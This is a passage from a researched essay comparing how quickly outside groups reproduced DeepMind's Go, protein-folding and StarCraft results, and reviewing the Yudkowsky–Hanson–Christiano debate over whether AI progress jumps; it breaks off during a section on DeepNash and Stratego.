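3. DeepMind named 19 equal contributors. One training run took about 1,400 TPU core-days, but the amount of computing for experiments is unknown.
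4. Co-evolution, attention, three-dimensional networks and direct prediction of coordinates were all in print. The Evoformer's triangle updates and its repeated exchange between alignment and pairs were new.
5. AlphaFold 2 gained 28 points on free-modelling targets in two years. It was one or two years ahead of the recent trend if that includes the first AlphaFold, and probably five to nine years ahead if it does not. Nobody has measured how much of this a team of the same size would have gained with the methods of 2018.

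## How soon others reproduced the results, and what stayed unsolved, 2017–2026

Attempts to copy DeepMind's programs give indirect evidence of what the company contributed. If small groups can match a result soon and cheaply, DeepMind mostly supplied an idea, or proof that the goal was within reach; otherwise, it mostly supplied resources.

Reproducing a program is easier than inventing it. People who reproduce one know that the goal is reachable, start from a design that works, skip most of the failed experiments and usually have faster chips. A quick and cheap copy therefore suggests that the result did not need a large laboratory's budget, but it does not suggest that a small group would have thought of the method.

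### Go: from 2,000 GPUs to 27

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and other large companies were among the first to rebuild it. Tencent produced PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* describes as a strong program based on AlphaGo Zero's design. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts this at 74 GPU-years, and DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go at 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

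Leela Zero ran on volunteers' own GPUs rather than a company's cluster, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) explains. The project took several years, partly because bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of the run. Its last networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo, but it had also trained on some games generated by ELF's networks, so part of its progress depended on Facebook's hardware.

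David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo. It trained on about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo. Wu estimated that KataGo's training used about 50 times less computation than ELF's and at least ten times less than Leela Zero's.

Some of the saving came from easing a conflict between AlphaZero's two training goals. Learning to judge positions works best with many quick games, because each game yields only one result, but learning to choose moves requires a deep search. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and a shallow one on the rest, and trained only on the turns with a full search. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of that corner helps locate the mistake, which the result alone can't do.

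Wu tested each change by removing it from a two-day training run and estimating how much longer KataGo then needed to reach the same strength.

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting final ownership and score | 1.65 |
| Giving parts of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 |
| Hand-designed Go features | 1.55 |
| Mixing full and shallow searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
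| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| All six multiplied together | 9.1 |

Ownership, score and the hand-designed features are specific to Go and account for a factor of 2.6. The other four changes could help in other problems and account for a factor of 3.6. A further factor of about 5.5 remains unexplained. Wu suspects that short test runs understate the value of his changes and that engineering differences account for the rest, but he lacked the resources to repeat Facebook's run and check.

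KataGo's 19-day training run took 513 GPU-days. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was much weaker, yet training its networks had taken about 1,450 GPU-days on slower chips. The main obstacle in Go was therefore knowing how to train the program. Large budgets still let labs get results sooner, since Facebook reached professional strength before anyone had found how to train with so little computing. Computing needs had already fallen in poker, where Pluribus computed its strategy for $144 soon after Libratus had needed a supercomputer.

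### Proteins: close in months, level in about two years

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, the runner-up at CASP14, started on a similar program before DeepMind had published its method, with only the outline DeepMind gave at the contest's conference to go on. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) presented the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the CASP14 results.

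The team tried many combinations of the ideas in DeepMind's outline. A network that passed information between the sequence alignment and a map of distances did considerably better than Baker's entry at CASP14. Adding a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, with each track used to refine the others throughout, improved the results further.

On the CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed every group except DeepMind, and Baek and colleagues describe its accuracy as "approaching" AlphaFold 2's. Researchers already knew these structures, so the comparison was not blind. But RoseTTAFold also ranked first among the servers in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, on 69 medium and hard targets in May and June 2021. Its models helped solve four crystal structures that researchers had been unable to solve starting from known structures. Models from Baker's previous program failed on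 all four.

Limited hardware may explain part of the remaining gap. The GPUs did not have enough memory for large proteins, so the team trained on pieces of 260 residues. Baek and colleagues also mention the network's design and DeepMind's use of more computing power for each prediction as possible reasons. For a protein of fewer than 400 residues, RoseTTAFold searched databases for an hour and a half, then ran for about ten minutes on one gaming GPU.

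OpenFold, which AlQuraishi co-founded in 2021, set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2, including the training code that DeepMind had not released. *OpenProteinSet* reports an OpenFold training run on 44 A100 GPUs. On 90 protein parts from CASP15, OpenFold averaged 73.8 GDT_TS points and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. Each average is uncertain by about five points either way, so the test showed no clear difference between them.

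OpenFold was only partly independent, however, because its team used DeepMind's finished network to generate extra training structures. DeepMind had trained a first network just to predict such structures, but doing the same would have cost the OpenFold team too much. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes OpenFold as matching AlphaFold 2 when trained from scratch, which does not account for this help. According to the same review, the sequence alignments alone required millions of CPU-hours.

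Drug companies, which AlQuraishi had criticised in 2018, helped to pay for OpenFold. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that they later gave it computing power worth millions of dollars because they did not want to depend on Google. A university group could match AlphaFold 2, but only with money from industry and DeepMind's published work. Reproducing the protein results took more resources than reproducing the Go results.

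### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind at first kept the trained network confidential and still restricts its use. Other groups responded with open models. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such programs for customers, lists Boltz-2 and Chai-1 as reproductions of AlphaFold 3 in its catalogue *Structure Prediction*, and the OpenFold team built OpenFold3.

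Training data now seems to limit these models more than network design does. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, five drug companies trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to other molecules. On a test set of 1,056 structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half, compared with about 40 percent for Boltz-2. The public archive has more than 200,000 structures, but one participant estimated that only about 10,000 contain a drug-like molecule. The study has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot freely test the improved model.

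### StarCraft: another large company

TStarBot-X, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, came closest to reproducing AlphaStar. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes 57 days of league training, compared with AlphaStar's 44. The program won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players, despite extra delay from a remote connection. All 12 games were Zerg against Zerg. AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster rank with all three races about a year earlier, so Tencent's result covers a much smaller part of the game.

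*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that an independent researcher would pay $3.2 million to repeat AlphaStar's training:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3.24 million

The $8 was Google's hourly price for a unit of four chips. If AlphaStar's 32 TPUs were single chips, the estimate falls to about $800,000. But it leaves out the 50,000 processor cores that ran the games, which would add roughly $600,000 at the rate used to calculate Pluribus's $144. Including them gives a range of about $1.4 million to $3.9 million for one successful run, excluding any earlier experiments.

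Resources probably mattered most in StarCraft. Tools, human games and the training method were all public by 2019, yet the closest result came from another large company. Much later research tried to improve AlphaStar's league, whose three kinds of agent require a lot of computation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites papers on this from 2020, 2021 and 2024. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still gives AlphaStar's 2019 ranking as the milestone in the game. AlphaStar left open whether a program with human limits on speed and vision could beat the best players in a long match, and there is little sign of progress on that question.

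### Lag and cost compared

| Original | Copy | Time until the copy | Computing | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | ELF OpenGo | Less than two years | 74 GPU-years | 20–0 against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Leela Zero | Several years of training | Donated, total unknown | Above ELF OpenGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | KataGo | About two years | 1.4 GPU-years | 60 percent of games against ELF OpenGo |
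| AlphaStar, 2019 | TStarBot-X | About a year | 57 days of league training | 11–1 against two Grandmasters, one race |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | RoseTTAFold | Seven and a half months | One gaming GPU per prediction | Below AlphaFold 2 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | OpenFold | About two years | 44 A100s, plus DeepMind's trained network | Level with AlphaFold 2 |

The computing figures cannot be compared directly. A GPU-year on V100s is a different amount of computation from one on A100s, and RoseTTAFold's figure is for running the program rather than training it. None of the figures includes failed experiments.

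The time each reproduction took depends on the starting date. ELF OpenGo took about three years, rather than less than two, if counted from the first AlphaGo paper in January 2016. RoseTTAFold's time is counted from a contest result, whereas the Go projects had a full paper to work from at the start.

### Losing to a program that amateurs can beat

KataGo later trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as in its original run. By then it was far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but Wang and colleagues found ways to beat it almost every time with programs that amateurs could defeat.

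Researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. In normal self-play, a program models its opponent as a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could search for positions KataGo would mishandle. It began by playing random moves against older, weaker versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary was trained in 20 GPU-days, about 0.1 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, which blocked this method, and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.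 KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing rule | Second adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100 percent |
| 4,096 positions | Yes | 95.7 percent |
| 10 million positions | No | 72 percent |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions made it harder to beat, but it remained beatable even when it searched a huge number.

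Training the second adversary took just under 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, or around 2,000 GPU-days, about four times what Wu's original run had needed. Finding the weakness took this much computation, but once it was known, human experts could learn to exploit it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary also beat other programs it had not trained against, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. In a separate study, Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games without search and 65 percent with a modest search.

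The rule about passing stopped the first trick and left KataGo about as strong as before, but it did not stop the second. KataGo's developers also tried adversarial training, in which the program learns from games that contain the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted.

The jump in ordinary play still stands despite these defeats, since professionals had lost to such programs for years without finding the weakness. But the defeats show a limit of Elo ratings, because no single scale can rank the players when KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. AlphaStar's league had included exploiters to guard against this kind of failure, but AlphaGo Zero and the programs that copied it relied on ordinary self-play, which left the weakness in place.

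### Complexes, RNA and drugs after AlphaFold 2

Protein prediction kept improving for one more contest, CASP15 in 2022. The organisers' description of the 2026 round, CASP (2026), reports a large increase in the accuracy of predicted complexes at CASP15, mainly from AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. *After AlphaFold*, CIISB's summary of a *Nature* report, quotes AlQuraishi as saying that "the low-hanging fruit has been picked" and Yang Zhang as saying that everyone was using AlphaFold.

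CASP16 in 2024 bore him out, and the organisers write that its results suggest a plateau. The outcome depended on the kind of molecule:

- **Single protein domains.** A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls this problem nearly solved, because predictors missed no target's overall fold. Irregular regions and changes caused by neighbouring chains still gave trouble.
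- **Complexes.** More than 30 percent of the targets were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult. An antibody develops within one animal, so it shares no long evolutionary history with its target for a program to read.
- **RNA.** Many models of single RNA molecules had the right overall shape, but *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* found that even the best models of several RNAs joined together rarely did. The CASP organisers write that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly without a similar known structure.
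- **Potential drugs.** Predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy, above all where few similar examples existed.

Proteins that change shape also remained difficult. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without the alternative shapes it would be tested on. CFold predicted 57 percent of those shapes correctly but systematically failed on proteins that switch between two different folds.

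The organisers chose the categories of CASP17 to concentrate on such failures. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 30 November 2026, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes in general and complexes with antibodies. The team's program runs several existing prediction engines in parallel and selects the best model. The information came from the supercomputing centre and consists of rankings without accuracy scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

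### Whether progress depended on DeepMind staying

In July 2026 The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work over the previous year and that nearly a quarter had left the company.

Their departure began after CASP16, so it cannot explain the plateau. In 2024 DeepMind was still working on the problem and released AlphaFold 3 while the contest was under way. Many groups used the new program, but the hard complexes remained difficult to predict. Missing data and weak evolutionary evidence explain this better than a lack of interest from a large laboratory.

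Work continued after the team broke up. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, DeepMind is still part of a collaboration that has added almost two million predicted complexes to a public database. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph wrote in August 2026 that scientists were not alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely done its job and researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. Universities had kept up. In *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*, Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report that their group at Purdue University ranked first for protein complexes by combining several existing models, a larger sequence database and some manual correction.

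## The dispute over what the jumps show, 2008–2021

AlphaGo and AlphaFold also became evidence in an older argument about how suddenly AI will overtake people in most kinds of work. The argument combines two questions: whether progress on neglected problems jumps when a large laboratory takes them up, and whether advanced AI as a whole will jump, so that a single project quickly goes from modest usefulness to abilities far beyond everyone else's. Two of the three main participants believed that progress on neglected problems jumps but still expected AI as a whole to advance steadily.

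### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Go

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself could gain ability fast enough for this to happen, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected ability to come from accumulated knowledge and from parts supplied by many companies, which would keep any single project from getting far ahead. The debate later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

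When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky called it a sign that little time might remain before advanced AI. He accepted that AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend and concluded that a new algorithm can break a smooth trend even when no program is improving itself. He was most alarmed that a fairly simple learning method had matched a skill that people learn by intuition, which suggested to him that human intelligence might not be very complicated either.

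The weakest part of this argument is the claim that AlphaGo was ten years ahead. It was that far ahead only when measured against the plateau after 2012, and Brundage attributed much of its lead to a larger team and better hardware.

During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that AlphaGo seemed to win games that had looked even to human observers. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post, and that it might take several years to learn what truly superhuman Go looked like.

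AlphaGo Zero arrived 19 months later, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence against Hanson. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that newcomers cannot advance quickly because they lack knowledge that others have built up over a long time. AlphaGo Zero did not use the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better as a result.

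That worked in Go, where self-play supplies as many games as a program needs. It failed in DeepMind's StarCraft tests, and AlphaFold depended on decades of experimental data. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that Hanson's side might now have to claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

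He also argued that one laboratory should not be able to get far ahead if AI depends on parts from many companies. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas such as residual networks. But other groups did build it within about two years. DeepMind's lead was real but short, and it relied partly on ideas from elsewhere, much as Hanson would have expected.

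The evidence better supported Yudkowsky's view about speed. Within about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals in games without a handicap to playing far better than any human, and no program redesigned itself along the way. He admitted that he had not predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied in 2016 that the sudden gain by one Go program was nothing unusual, because a single innovation can greatly improve one firm's product, in software as elsewhere. National economies grow much more steadily because they combine the work of many firms that share ideas. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across nearly all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a product's. He therefore expected many teams to build it together.

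Hanson made a related argument in an interview with Open Philanthropy (2016). He thinks the brain has many different modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. If a system's performance is the average quality of its modules, doubling the quality of one module raises performance by 50 percent when there are two modules, but by only 5 percent when there are 20.

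In 2017 he gave much the same answer about AlphaGo Zero. In his view, it added one more simple tool to the several in computer science that already beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most software still consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that finding the last missing tool would let its discoverers overtake the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that progress on a narrow problem can jump. They disagreed about whether the same is true of broad abilities, and a program that plays only Go offers little evidence on that. Hanson said he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects in which AI programs combined unusually broad abilities with unusually large single gains. By 2021 Yudkowsky was also citing GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which handled many kinds of text task with one network. GPT-3's breadth makes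 it more relevant to Hanson's argument than Go, but it doesn't show that one project can overtake everyone else.

### Christiano's explanation: research spending

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained the jumps differently. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that extremely powerful AI will be preceded by slightly weaker AI that will already have changed the world a great deal. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 to 4 percent he took as normal in 2021.

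Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay online in September 2021. Christiano said he would measure progress in Go by plotting Elo ratings against research spending as well as time, and he guessed that AlphaGo would then look unremarkable. He used the phrase "pull an AlphaGo" to describe a large laboratory taking over a problem on which one programmer had set the record. He thought that even then the jump amounts to only a few years of progress.

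This is the idea behind the effort-adjusted trend. Christiano did not commit to a formula, but one that fits his description is

*P* = *a* + *b* log₂ *S*

where *P* is performance, *S* is everything spent on the problem so far, and each doubling of *S* adds *b* points. Suppose people have spent $1 million on one problem and $10 billion on another. A laboratory that spends $15 million on the cheap problem doubles the total four times and gains 4*b* points. The same $15 million raises the total on the expensive problem by 0.15 percent and gains almost nothing. Four doublings there would take $150 billion.

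Christiano drew two predictions from this. Problems that have received little money are easier to improve than those that have received a lot. And because people will spend enormous sums on any technology close to AGI, nobody will be able to do there what DeepMind did in Go. In a later exchange that November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what this assumes, and Christiano put it in two parts:

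- When many people are working on something and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps are rare.
- When something is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it.

He said these statements describe what usually happens and are not laws. They explain how he could accept that progress on neglected problems comes in jumps and still expect AI as a whole to progress more smoothly.

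Neither man drew the graph of Go ratings against spending, and Christiano said he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games. The available figures allow a rough check. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, about ten times as many as the one or two behind earlier programs, or 3.3 doublings. If team size alone explained AlphaGo's lead of 809 Elo points on a machine with two GPUs, each doubling would have to add about 240 points. That is possible, but nobody had measured how much a bigger team improved a Go program, because the earlier teams had all been small. Without an independent estimate of *b*, any jump can be made to fit the trend by choosing the value of *b* afterwards.

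Christiano was probably right that AlphaGo was only a few years early, and his explanation agrees with Brundage's. But the claim that spending accounts for the whole jump is still a guess.

### When one missing idea matters

Yudkowsky's main objection was that progress in ideas differs from progress in performance. A program with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may still perform far below 95 percent of the level it would reach with all 20. He pointed out that most of what went into AlphaGo, including its basic calculations and training methods, was already common in AI, yet its playing strength broke the trend.

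DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo partly support him, since one new component, the value network, accounted for about half of the program's lead when it ran on a single machine. But without the value network, AlphaGo would still have been the strongest program of its time.

AlphaFold 2 was his more recent example. He said that DeepMind had combined many pieces with precedents scattered across AI, and that nobody else knew how to build something that complicated. The first AlphaFold had shown a promising direction, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to begin replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure.

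Progress on protein structure is harder to explain on Christiano's view than progress on Go. DeepMind's rivals together probably had more people and computing power than DeepMind, so total spending on the problem can't explain why AlphaFold 2 was so far ahead. AlQuraishi credits a skilled team with a shared goal, which is closer to Yudkowsky's explanation.

But DeepMind had invented some of the most important parts of AlphaFold 2, which made it more than a new combination of old pieces. Baker's laboratory came close to its accuracy within months, so the know-how soon spread beyond DeepMind.

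Christiano replied by switching to an economic measure, saying he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it had cost. AlphaFold 2 did not surprise him by this measure because he guessed that its economic value was small, although he said he did not know what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem. His position is consistent, but a program can be years ahead of the trend in accuracy without being ahead of any economic trend. Yudkowsky also thought that neither version of AlphaFold had affected the world much so far, because regulators and bureaucracy held medicine back more than limits in the science did.

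For AI as a whole, Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution than on DeepMind. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select animals for their ability to build technology, whereas engineers will try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that the example still proves that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a huge range of new abilities, whatever process finds it.

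He also expected self-improvement to have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the outcome. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, less than 0.01 percent of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. The two disagreed about whether AI research behaves like this. Go and protein folding cannot settle the question, because neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold designed its own successor.

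### Where a field begins and ends

Christiano's prediction depends on knowing whether a field is crowded, which depends on what counts as the field. Yudkowsky noted that companies were already spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared. No other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was building a Go program, so Go was neglected even though software was not. Similarly, many people were working on transport when the Wright brothers flew, but few on aeroplanes.

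A reader commenting on one of the later dialogues turned this into a general objection. If a small group built AGI with some new method, "Technology X", after the world had spent trillions on AI, a defender of Christiano's theory could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so the jump was to be expected. If defenders can always redefine the field afterwards, the theory doesn't rule anything out. The reader also asked how anyone could be confident that no such method remained to be found.

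Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody may pay attention until it has already won, but in a big field, people notice its promise early and invest heavily while it is still behind. The two methods then improve along fairly smooth curves, and observers can estimate when the curves will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. He allowed one exception, a private project that works in secret for perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything. Outsiders would then see a jump, although the people working on it had seen steady progress.

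His reply makes the theory testable because it implies a warning period, which should be longer in larger fields. In Go the warning was short: the best published network was still losing to a strong tree-search program ten months before AlphaGo beat a professional. Facebook and DeepMind had both noticed the new method and invested in it before it overtook the old one, as Christiano would predict, but people outside those companies had less than a year to react. In protein structure, neural networks were already improving contact prediction two years before AlphaFold won at CASP13.

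The reader was not fully satisfied, objecting that a warning period might make AI progress predictable a year ahead but not ten, and that a dangerous system might do harm before it became a commercial product. Christiano was less certain than the reader had assumed. He gave about a 30 percent chance to world output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance to something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario.

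Christiano and Yudkowsky had already tested the boundary on a real case in their November exchange. EfficientZero, a program published in 2021, learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and its average score was nearly three times the previous best. By one outside estimate, the most data-efficient version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky thought at first that this refuted Christiano, because he considered such programs a likely route to AGI and DeepMind had put considerable effort into MuZero.

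Christiano disagreed. He pointed out that a much smaller academic group had held the record for learning from so few frames, that MuZero had not been designed for that task, and that people had worked on the task for only about two years. He guessed that efficiency had already improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. He thought that probably more than a tenth of the progress on such a small problem would come in jumps of this kind. He estimated that anything close to advanced AI would attract at least a thousand times as much work.

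Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view required AGI to come from mainstream AI research rather than from an odd area where nobody had yet spent much. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". Their disagreement about AI as a whole is clearest on this point. Both expected jumps in neglected areas like EfficientZero's. Yudkowsky thought AGI might well come from one, since many past inventions came from slightly outside the areas getting most of the money. Christiano thought that by the time AGI arrived, investors would have funded the neglected areas too.

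### What AI Impacts' survey adds

In April 2020, Grace reported on AI Impacts' search for historical jumps in about 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Ten events stood out clearly from the trend and each equaled more than a century of earlier progress. They included the first working transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. Another five clear jumps each equaled between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 events equaled more than ten years of progress, but in trends so irregular that the jumps may not mean much.

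Large, clear jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends and accounted for 14 percent of all progress on average. These figures are too high to use as general rates, because AI Impacts mostly picked trends in which someone suspected a jump, and had offered rewards for suggestions. Grace treats the share of trends with a large jump as an upper limit at best.

The survey included only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess progress was smooth, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two cases are not much evidence about AI, and computer chess had plenty of people working on it. The survey did not include Go, poker, proteins or StarCraft.

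The survey also does not show whether jumps are more common on neglected problems, because AI Impacts did not measure how much effort had gone into each trend. Grace left the question open.

In a dialogue with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra gave a more specific version of the idea while explaining Christiano's view. She expected smooth progress in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in measures that hardly anyone is trying to improve, such as the height an aircraft reaches. On this view, the Wright brothers' first flight was no exception, because it had no immediate effect on the travel industry.

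Grace's data give this some indirect support. She counted 16 trends in product features that were not the main point of the activity, such as the size of ships. These trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including the unclear ones, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. Two measures of ship size account for 19 of the roughly 74 jumps in product features, and those 19 disappear if one fits an accelerating curve. Without these two measures, the average is still about 3.9. Nuclear weapons also fit the pattern. They were thousands of times more powerful than earlier explosives of the same weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. However, a secondary feature isn't the same as a neglected problem, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

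The survey also has a good example of the boundary problem. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. At the rate ships had been improving, that jump equalled more than a century of progress. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years and could not compete until they had the range to cross the ocean. Grace makes the same point about missiles, whose jump people could plausibly have predicted by following the progress of rockets. Both cases fit Christiano's two crossing curves well, and they show that a predictable crossing can still produce a very large jump when the new method must pass a threshold before anyone can use it.

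The participants in the dialogue disagreed about whether any of this matters for AGI. Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, argued that large leaps are rare because thousands or millions of people contribute ideas and their discoveries average out. He concluded that a theory in which AGI arrives through a huge leap requires an unusual event and should be considered less probable for that reason. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's moderator, objected that whether a simple algorithm for general intelligence exists has nothing to do with the length of bridges. Yudkowsky agreed with Bensinger.

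Shulman's argument is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about a technology. It matters less as people learn more about that technology, and the survey's selected trends could not give a precise rate in any case.

### Attempts to agree on a bet

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, because he thought someone who claims that events keep proving him right should be able to say in advance what he expects. Cotra suggested taking a set of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break above their trends within two or three years.

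Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble agreeing on terms for a bet. Yudkowsky expected both of them to predict the near future by extending existing trends, and he thought measured trends were especially likely to continue because researchers try to improve on the measures. His most distinctive predictions were about the period just before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, when it would be too late for a bet to be useful. Christiano was more specific about what would seriously challenge his view, which was someone achieving a major AI application through a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He wanted numbers for how major the application had to be and how few people could be working in the field.

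## Large labs in other neglected problems, 2018–2026

People remember Go, protein structure and StarCraft because DeepMind did well at them. To test fairly whether large labs usually make fast progress on neglected problems, we also need to look at less famous attempts, including unsuccessful ones. A suitable problem is one that was neglected before a newcomer arrived with much more money or computing power than the people already working on it. The board game Stratego, weather forecasting, robot hands and the computer game NetHack fit this description closely enough to be useful comparisons.

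These four cases are not a random sample. Companies rarely publish the projects they abandon, so nobody knows how many neglected problems large laboratories have failed to solve. AI Impacts had a similar problem when it picked historical trends in which someone already suspected a jump. The cases can show where a large effort falls short, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

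### DeepNash and Stratego

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret on their own side of the board. A player attacks by moving a piece onto an enemy piece. Both sides then reveal the two pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy's flag wins the game. Players can always see where the enemy's pieces are, but they don't know the types of most of them.

Programmers had competed at Stratego for years before DeepMind introduced its own program, DeepNash. A program called Probe won the computer world championship in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and students at an Australian university entered five more programs in a contest in 2012. All of these programs played like amateurs, according to the DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022).

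The methods that had worked in poker did not carry over, because they keep track of every hand the opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 such hands, whereas a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. (DeepMind's figure of 10^66 seems to count both players' arrangements together.)

DeepNash therefore doesn't search at all. A neural network chooses each move directly, and DeepMind trained it by self-play without human games. Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles when players hide information, much as the probabilities in rock-paper-scissors keep swinging. DeepMind damped the swings with a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics:

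1. The program takes some strategy as a reference and changes the rewards, so that players pay a price for using an action more often than the reference does.
2. Both sides learn under the changed rewards until their strategies settle.
3. The settled strategies become the new reference, and the program starts again.

Leaving out the part that depends on the opponent, the changed reward for action *a* is

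*r* − *η* ln ( *π*(*a*) / *π*ref(*a*) )

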